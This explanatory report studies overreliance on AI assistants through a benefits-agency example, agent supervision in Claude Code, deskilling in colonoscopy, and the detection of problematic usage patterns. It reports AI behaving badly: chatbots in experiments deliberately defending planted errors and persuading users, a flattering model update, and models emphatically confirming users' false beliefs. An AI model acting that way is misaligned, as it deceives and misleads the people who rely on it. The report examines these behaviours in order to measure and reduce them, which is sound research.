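The test probably makes caseworkers look more careful than they are, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. They know that someone is watching, and they meet wrong answers far more often than at work. Having to answer first also makes them think about the question, which Schemmer and colleagues name as a possible reason for less overreliance. The agency can check the effect of answering first by giving a second group the assistant's answer straight away. If that group ends up with the planted wrong answers much more often, the two-step test understates overreliance.

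The method also works only for tasks with a right answer. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, measures of whether users accept or reject advice come mostly from research on systems that predict a single label, such as "fake" or "genuine". A caseworker who uses the assistant to draft a letter may instead keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete a third. The agency could still plant a wrong deadline or amount in a draft and see whether the caseworker corrects it.

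### Planting errors without doing harm

A planted error must never reach a real claim, because a caseworker who misses it could deny a family money it is owed. The agency should run the test on a separate copy of the assistant with invented or closed claims, even though testing the live assistant may seem more realistic. It should also keep the false answers out of the live system's logs and rulebook, where someone might later mistake them for real ones.

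Caseworkers can also keep applying a false rule from the test when they return to work. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 percent after they talked to the model, although their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. At the end, the researchers gave everyone all the questions with the correct answers. The agency should do this before anyone returns to work, and should point out each planted error and the passage that would have exposed it.

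The test requires some deception, because it would be useless if people knew which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and their consent form told participants that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. The agency can be more open by telling the panel that it has planted some wrong answers, though this will make people more wary.

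Freely given consent is harder to obtain from employees than from students, because it is hard to refuse an employer's request. If the agency accepts only volunteers, it may get the most confident or conscientious caseworkers. It could instead invite caseworkers at random, let them decline without giving a reason, and report how many did. The reviewers should delete the names once they have calculated the group figures.

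## Judging reliance from ordinary use

The test with planted errors covers 40 caseworkers once a quarter. Ordinary use produces far more evidence, because the assistant gives about 60,000 answers about eligibility a quarter and many lead to a decision in a case file. Reviewers can find out how often caseworkers accepted these answers, but they can't tell how often caseworkers should have accepted them, because nobody knows at the time which answers are right.

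A high acceptance rate can mean a good system or careless users. Suppose two offices each accept 94 percent of the assistant's answers. In the first, 97 percent of the answers are right, and caseworkers accept 96 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. In the second, 90 percent are right, and caseworkers accept 94 percent of both kinds. For every 100 answers the assistant gives, the first office accepts about one wrong answer and the second accepts more than nine.

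The same problem arises with Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. Until recently, it asked by default for the user's permission before each action. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how often users would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic tested this in a separate experiment by replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the requests with an automated check.

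### What each sign can show

The agency's logs and case files contain several signs of how caseworkers use the answers, and each has more than one explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker copies an answer without edits | Nobody checked it | It was right, and a check found nothing to change |
| Decision follows within seconds | There was no time for a check | The caseworker already knew the rule |
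| Caseworker opens the linked passage | An attempt to check | The caseworker didn't read it, or the passage was out of date |
| Caseworker overrides the answer | Independent judgement | The answer was right and the caseworker wrong |
| Someone corrects the decision later | An error got through | Corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed |
| Decisions get worse during an outage | Caseworkers depend on the assistant | Outages are stressful, and the sample is small |

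Decision times are more useful for ruling out a check than for proving one. At 240 words a minute, a caseworker needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word passage, so someone who decides after five seconds has not read it. Taking five minutes doesn't prove that they read it, because they may have been on the phone. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) defines complacency as checking less because one believes the system doesn't need it, and points out that fully attentive people can be complacent, so a log full of activity doesn't prove that they worked carefully.

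The override rate is also ambiguous. Both offices above override 6 percent of answers, but about a third of the answers the first office overrides are wrong, compared with a tenth in the second.

These signs are more informative when reviewers compare topics. If the agency warns staff that housing answers are unreliable, caseworkers should start opening the links in those answers more often than links in other answers. If they don't, the warning has probably failed.

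### Turning acceptance into an estimate of overreliance

Benefits specialists can later check a random sample of accepted answers to estimate how many were wrong. Suppose caseworkers accepted 54,000 of the quarter's 60,000 eligibility answers and overrode 6,000. Specialists check 400 of the accepted answers and find 20 wrong, or 5 percent, which suggests that caseworkers accepted about 2,700 wrong answers in all.

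To calculate what share of the assistant's errors got through, the specialists must also check some overridden answers. If 25 out of 100 are wrong, caseworkers caught about 1,500 errors. The full estimate, again with invented figures, is:

| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 51,300 | 4,500 | 55,800 |
| Wrong answers | 2,700 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| Total | 54,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

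Caseworkers followed 64 percent of the wrong answers (2,700 of 4,200) and overrode 8 percent of the right ones (4,500 of 55,800). With samples of this size, the true rate at which they followed wrong answers could plausibly be between about 51 and 76 percent.

Reviewers could do less work by using the 400 random answers that the specialists already check each quarter. The specialists found 28 errors in the first review, so reviewers would need to open only those 28 case files to see how many of the errors caseworkers followed. The margin of error would be wider, at about 17 percentage points either way.

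Both methods depend on matching conversations to decisions. The assistant can't open case files, so caseworkers would have to enter a case number when they ask a question. Some questions will lead to no decision, and reviewers should count those separately. The specialists should judge each answer before they learn what the caseworker decided, since that decision could influence them.

The 64 percent includes errors that no caseworker could have spotted, such as those based on the outdated housing rule, and errors that caseworkers would have made anyway. Reviewers need the two-step test, which measures relative self-reliance, to find out how often caseworkers abandoned a right answer because of the assistant's advice.

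### Signs of overreliance during a conversation

Records of mouse and keyboard activity are much more detailed than records of whether users accepted the AI's output. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched such records for signs of overreliance in 77 people, recruited from two universities, who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

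The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, make 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and defend these mistakes when challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in a person's final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. Software then cut the activity records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 passed checks on separate data, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance.

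Five patterns emerged:

- In trip planning, people who overrelied pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People who relied less on the chatbot often read the task carefully before they did anything else.
- In the ranking task, some people who overrelied went back to the chatbot before placing each item. Others read its reply once and then ranked the items on their own.
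- In the summary, people who overrelied scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks, while others made small corrections at particular points.
- Some people who overrelied paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot's answer, and then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern shows why hesitation shouldn't be counted as checking. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed, "and it convinced me." Jones and colleagues found the same danger when their model argued with students. If reviewers counted every follow-up question as a check, they would record some of the most harmful conversations as careful ones.

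The patterns are correlations, and some come from very few people. Only seven participants were in the group that kept returning to the chatbot, and nine in the group that hesitated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce similar behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The benefits agency could use the share of unedited copying to decide where specialists should check more answers, but it has no good reason to flag individual caseworkers for copying without editing.

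### The offloading score

For long tasks such as writing software, there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much of the work a person left to AI. Software records clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and language models turn these into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes down the steps that an average person would have taken without it. If the real work took n steps and the imagined work without AI takes m, then:

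offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a caseworker writes a letter in ten steps and uses the assistant for two of them. Without the assistant, each of those two would have taken six steps. The whole letter would then have taken 20 steps, so the score is 0.5.

To test the score, the researchers had 40 experienced freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018), which is 46 percent higher, although the paper's abstract says 43 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of AI interactions, the time spent with AI, the share of code that came from AI, or the developers'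 own ratings of mental effort.

At least one of the four measures may still be useful. The share of code from AI was 15.2 percent in the one-hour group and 5.2 percent in the other, a large difference that a bigger study might well have confirmed (p = 0.072). The ratings of mental effort were almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56.

A high offloading score doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. The researchers asked each developer ten questions about the program they had just built, and those with higher scores understood their programs only slightly less well (r = −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when they left out a group who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs, but they chose that group after seeing the results. Five of the 11 developers in that group had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have been learning from it.

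The score also depends on a model's guess about how people would work without AI, and the researchers have tested it only against time pressure. To collect the score from live work, the benefits agency would have to record the screens of people who handle medical and financial details. The agency shouldn't do that, but it could try the score with a few volunteers on invented claims.

### Supervising agents

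An agent may take dozens of actions for one request, so its user has to decide which to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this changed with experience among users of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent among new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

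Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. The company's later figures also fit this interpretation. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions, so they seem to examine some decisions more closely than others.

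The same data could also reflect growing complacency. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but users who have switched approval off can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if people stopped fewer mistakes overall. Some interruptions had little to do with supervision, since 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that users started with manual approval because it was the default. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

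Deciding between these readings requires knowing what share of the agent's mistakes users stopped. Experts could review sessions from the same users early and late in their experience, on tasks of similar difficulty, and count the serious mistakes and how many of them the users stopped. If users stopped 30 out of 100 early on and 45 out of 100 later, their supervision would have improved. If they stopped only 15 out of 100 later, they would have become complacent, no matter how often they interrupted.

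Planting a dangerous request for users at different levels of experience would give an answer sooner. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is evidence of fatigue within a session, not of complacency that builds up over months. The low refusal rates also suggest that requiring approval for every action was weak supervision, so experienced users may have lost little by giving it up.

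Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. A rise in automatic approval after that date may therefore reflect the new default rather than greater trust. Reviewers of any agent need to know when its default settings changed.

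The results may not apply outside software either, because developers can run a program to see whether it works. Sending a benefits payment doesn't show the agency whether the payment was correct.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system for a long time may get worse at working without it. The strongest evidence of this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen in late 2021. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others, and the paper compares examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

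The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the patients and other trends over time as possible explanations. Workload is another possible explanation, because the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and doctors in a hurry may miss more. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

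A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
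|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterward was no different from their rate before they had it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

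A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years with or without AI, which could hide a loss of skill. Such a loss is plausible enough to be worth measuring, but nobody has shown that it is common or permanent.

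Caseworkers at the benefits agency need to be able to work without the assistant when it is down. They also need to know the rules to notice when it is wrong. Some people doubt that losing unaided skill would matter. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up their view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the opposing view as the worry that an unsupervised AI could make mistakes on a massive scale.

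Outages give the agency a rough measure of that skill, but they are rare, and staff may put difficult claims aside until the assistant is back. Caseworkers' first answers in the quarterly two-step test are a better measure and require no extra testing. With 800 first answers, of which 70 percent are right, the margin of error is at least 3 points. A fall to 60 percent within a year would therefore show a clear decline in skill, provided that the questions hadn't become harder. The agency should report results separately for people hired after the launch, since they may never have learned to do the work unaided.

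### Microsoft's framework for product teams

*Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) gives product teams a procedure for making the changes needed to the product or the training once reviewers find overreliance. Microsoft designed it for systems that draw on a reliable source, such as a specialised database, so it suits an assistant that draws on a rulebook.

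The team first assesses the risk. It asks what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how often, and how easily users can spot them. The team then considers what happens when users accept a mistake, and which users are most likely to do so. People who are new to a job or know little about AI are at higher risk of accepting mistakes. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline that would follow a serious failure.

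Next, the team works towards three goals, which Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived from obstacles to appropriate reliance that they had seen in several studies. The benefits agency could apply them like this:

| Goal | Change to the assistant | Test with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic picture of the system | List the topics on which it makes the most mistakes | Can they name those topics? |
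| Signal when to verify | Mark answers that depend on recently changed rules | Do they check marked answers more often? |
| Make verification easier | Show the passage and its date next to the answer | Do they find planted errors faster? |

The online version, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, warns that such changes can backfire. Explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and so can the mere presence of sources. Microsoft also tells teams to ask whether the sources and explanations are reliable, which might have exposed the housing fault.

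Microsoft says overreliance is not a solved problem, and its framework sets no thresholds. The framework also relies mainly on usability tests and other research with users, who may behave differently in ordinary work. The agency should therefore repeat the specialists' check of which answers caseworkers followed and which they overrode after each change. If the change works, caseworkers should follow fewer than 64 percent of the wrong answers without overriding more than 8 percent of the right ones.

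## Problematic patterns of use and how they are found

Caseworkers can do harm with the assistant even when its answers are right. Suppose a caseworker wants to refuse a claim and asks whether the claimant's irregular earnings exceed the income limit. The answer is no. The caseworker asks again without mentioning that part of the money was a one-off payment, and the answer is yes. Both answers are correct for the facts given, but a caseworker who does this regularly will deny people money they are owed.

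A problematic usage pattern is a recurring way of using a system that harms the user or others, even if no single message looks harmful. A bad output, such as an outdated housing rule, is a fault in one reply, and the agency running the system can correct it without knowing anything about the user. A rule violation is use that the agency or the developer has forbidden. A problematic pattern can involve behavior that breaks no rule, such as rewording a question, and some forbidden uses harm nobody.

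Heavy use alone does not show that there is a problem. A caseworker who asks 40 questions a day may be new to the job, and someone who talks to a chatbot for hours may be learning Spanish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from emotional reliance, in which a person shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Reviewers can use hours of use to decide where to look, but they also need to know what the person is giving up.

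### Sorting patterns by victim and by unit

Patterns differ in whom they harm and in how much of the record a reviewer must read to recognise them. The smallest sufficient amount can be a message, a conversation, one user's history or the activity of several accounts. These examples are invented:

| What a reviewer must read | Harm mainly to the user | Harm mainly to others |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Someone writes that they plan to end their life | A caseworker pastes in a claimant's medical notes |
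| One conversation | A user's belief in a plot against them grows with each reply that confirms it | A caseworker rewords a question until the answer supports a refusal |
| One user's history | Over several months, someone gives up friends for nightly talks with a chatbot | A caseworker looks for grounds to refuse claims mainly from one group of claimants |
| Several accounts | Members of a forum share instructions that make a chatbot pose as a prophet | A fraud ring divides its work among many accounts |

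Patterns further down the table are harder to find because reviewers have to connect records that a system may store separately or delete. Reviewers also have to read more about each person.

The benefits agency should start with harm to others, since caseworkers make decisions about claimants. The developer of a public chatbot has to check for every pattern in the table. Overreliance on factual advice can also be a problematic pattern, but reviewers can measure it by comparing answers with decisions. Most of the patterns above can't be measured this way because there are no correct answers to check against.

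### From a definition to a rate

Reviewers can use five steps to find a pattern and estimate how common it is. The agency could apply these steps to the rewording pattern as follows.

**Experts help write the definition.** Benefits specialists and caseworkers specify that the pattern counts when a caseworker asks about the same claim at least twice, changes or omits a relevant fact, and stops at an answer that supports a refusal. They also specify what doesn't count, such as correcting a mistake in the first question. OpenAI calls its detailed definitions "taxonomies" and had outside mental health and safety experts review them.

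Two specialists separately label the same 300 conversations and compare their labels. Where they disagree, the definition they are applying is usually too vague. Some disagreement will remain even among experts. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Two people who each called half the replies desirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

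Specialists can't read 120,000 conversations, so a language model acts as a classifier and applies the definition to all of them. The agency has to choose how readily the classifier flags a conversation, because a lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. For rare problems, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a condition affects one user in 10,000 and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it flags about 100 unaffected users for each affected one.

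**People should check a sample of the classifier's results.** Suppose the classifier flags 600 conversations. Specialists read 200 of them and confirm 120, which suggests that about 360 of the 600 are real cases. They also read some of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the classifier missed, then correct the count for both wrongly flagged and missed cases.

**A review should report rates by user as well as by message or conversation**, because the same conversation rate can come from many users or a few. If the true number is 360, the pattern occurs in 0.3 percent of the quarter's conversations. If 300 caseworkers are responsible, they make up 15 percent of the staff, and the agency probably has a problem with training or with pressure to refuse claims. If 12 caseworkers are responsible, they make up only 0.6 percent of the staff, and each has done it 30 times.

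A user rate also can't be interpreted unless the report gives the period it covers. The share of users who show a sign at least once will be larger over a quarter than over a week, while the share of messages that show one may not change.

### OpenAI's figures on distress and attachment

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on more than 800 million weekly users:

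| Sign | Users in a given week | Number of people | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. For suicide, the user rate includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

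OpenAI produced the estimates with its taxonomies and automated detection, but did not publish the sample size or the classifier's error rates. It called the figures an initial analysis that might change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are so rare. It also said it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Platformer's totals are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

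The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer cites a charity's estimate that about one in eight young adults in the United States seriously considered suicide in 2024. Any product this popular would therefore have many troubled users. To learn whether the chatbot harms people's mental health, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

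A developer can more easily measure how the system responds to such users. OpenAI compared a new version of GPT-5, its default model at the time, with older models in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Replies that passed an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
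| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' ratings showed smaller improvements than the automated measures, but the comparison isn't exact because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians' ratings and the automated test were also based on deliberately difficult conversations, so neither shows how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

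Someone still has to define a good reply. OpenAI published an example in which a user prefers talking to ChatGPT over real people. The model's reply recommends human company and ends by asking what makes conversations with it easier. Platformer objected that this question invites a dependent user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. A classifier trained on OpenAI's definition would presumably rate the reply as good, so outsiders should be able to read the definitions as well as the scores.

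OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the test sets, and the company used them again for GPT-5.1. The new tests closed a gap like the one that let the flattering update through in April 2025.

### Why checking conversations one at a time misses slow escalation

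Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening for a quarter. In the first weeks, they ask for help sleeping. Later they complain that their friends are tiring, then mention a cancelled visit, and finally write that nobody else understands them. A classifier that looks at each conversation separately may rate them all as mild. The worrying sign is the change over the quarter, which doesn't appear in any single conversation.

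To find such patterns, reviewers would have to draw a random sample of users and read each person's conversations in order. Reading a random sample of conversations won't help much. If reviewers draw one conversation in 1,000, the chance that they draw even two of this person's 90 conversations is about 0.4 percent.

Tests can also miss problems that escalate within one long conversation. The nonprofit Common Sense Media (2025) assessed chatbots as mental health support for teenagers and found that strong performance on single replies masked failures over many turns. A chatbot may therefore score well when tested with one alarming message but not in an hour-long conversation.

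OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to address both problems. The company trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when it answers a later, apparently harmless request. For risks that emerge across separate conversations, another model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

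In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. When the risks were spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot calculate from these figures how many replies were still unsafe.

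The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some presumably contain mistakes, and a false note about suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. The method also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so someone who is gradually replacing friends with a chatbot may never say anything that would lead to a note.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also testing models with simulated users who react to each reply, so that a conversation can get worse as it goes on. The test counts replies that break OpenAI's policies anywhere in the conversation, not just at the end. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that month's update, reports that 90.1 percent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm were acceptable, compared with 96.7 percent for the model it replaced, as measured after a June update. The share of unacceptable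 replies had therefore tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. Changes in the mental health and emotional reliance scores were not statistically significant.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in a trial with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. The decision has some merit, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the new model still scored higher than every version before June. But conversations about self-harm are so rare that a trial with real users can easily miss a change in them. A reviewer should treat the simulated result as an open finding until OpenAI explains it.

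Regular figures on how common these patterns are would also help. Platformer hoped for an update within six months to a year of the October 2025 estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users and that a court had combined several mental health lawsuits against the company, but gave no new rates. OpenAI's two posts on the subject in May gave none either. Without a second measurement by the same method, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the share of users in distress has risen or fallen.

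Even reliable detection is useless if nobody acts on it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers failures in a system meant to warn parents when a teenager was in danger. Reviewers should therefore test the whole process, from the worrying message to the alert on a parent's phone, not only the classifier.

### Conversations that may distort beliefs, values or actions

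*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public study of such patterns. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to look for "disempowerment". They define this as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values.

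A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion: the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the AI decide what is right or who is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

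A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might increase the danger: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

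Of the three kinds, severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The rates for the other two kinds were lower but above one in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was much more common, at about one conversation in 300.

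The 0.076 percent is close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent for possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed certain symptoms in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the AI might mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5 percent for society and culture and for health and wellness, but below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. A developer that reports only an overall rate could therefore see it fall because more programmers had signed up.

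The study also found that the AI often agreed emphatically with false beliefs that users already had, but seldom invented them. Users built on each confirmation, and most conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated in this way. Conversations about values and actions usually did not escalate, with users returning for another verdict or another message to send.

In some conversations, harm had evidently already happened. In 0.048 percent, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some then acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted in a way that did not fit their own values. Some regretted sending a message the AI had written, and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

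#### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with those of human raters, and more than 95 percent were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the published rates may be somewhat too low.

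Summaries of the flagged conversations revealed another error in the classifier. It was supposed to find users who treated the AI as their master, but in many of the flagged conversations, users ordered the AI to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture of behaviour, not precise rates. The results apply only to Claude, since other chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

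#### Trends and user ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released.

The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued over several months instead of happening all at once. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. A random sample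 drawn in the same way each quarter would rule out the change in who leaves ratings, but not the other explanations.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, since the signs of this often included regret.

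A developer that trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward the behaviour it should prevent, as OpenAI seems to have done with its flattering update. Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model, a program used in training that predicts which reply people would favour. They used it to select the best of several replies to each of 360 invented prompts. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the replies overall. This result is milder than the users' ratings suggest, but it also means that the preference model did not correct the problem.

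### Misuse against other people

Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, since a chatbot shouldn't help such people achieve their aims. Investigators search for that kind of misuse by following particular accounts and looking for connections between them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, ordinary criminals, spyware companies, and politically motivated individuals. One operation used a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, and another built a system to identify and monitor dissidents.

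Investigators can find some of these patterns only by comparing accounts. Several clusters of activity by suspected members of one extortion group looked unrelated because each had its own tools and ways of working. Anthropic concluded that they belonged together after comparing their methods and aims. It also warns that investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker from an attack's sophistication, since individuals with AI can now do what once took a skilled team.

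Anthropic's report is useful for deciding what to look for, but it can't show whether misuse is increasing. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The number of cases found also depends on how many investigators are looking and what they have been told to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

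The benefits agency has no team of investigators, but each quarter it can ask the developer's staff whether they have found any misuse of the agency's accounts. It can also look for identical questions from many caseworkers. These may come from a shared template, which could be helpful or could leave out facts in the claimant's favour.

### Privacy and what it hides

Finding these patterns requires a person or a program to read private conversations. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude without staff reading the transcripts, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their study. A language model writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model then summarises each group without quoting anyone at length. The researchers read the summaries and the overall counts.

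This protects people, but it limits what reviewers can learn:

- Privacy restrictions confined the study to single conversations, so it could not detect harm that develops over several months.
- The researchers noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Someone who reads only the summaries has no way to spot such errors.
- Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. That is why the researchers had to study the trend with rated conversations, which are a less representative sample.
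- Grouping favours common behaviour, so a dangerous pattern among three or four people may disappear into a larger group.

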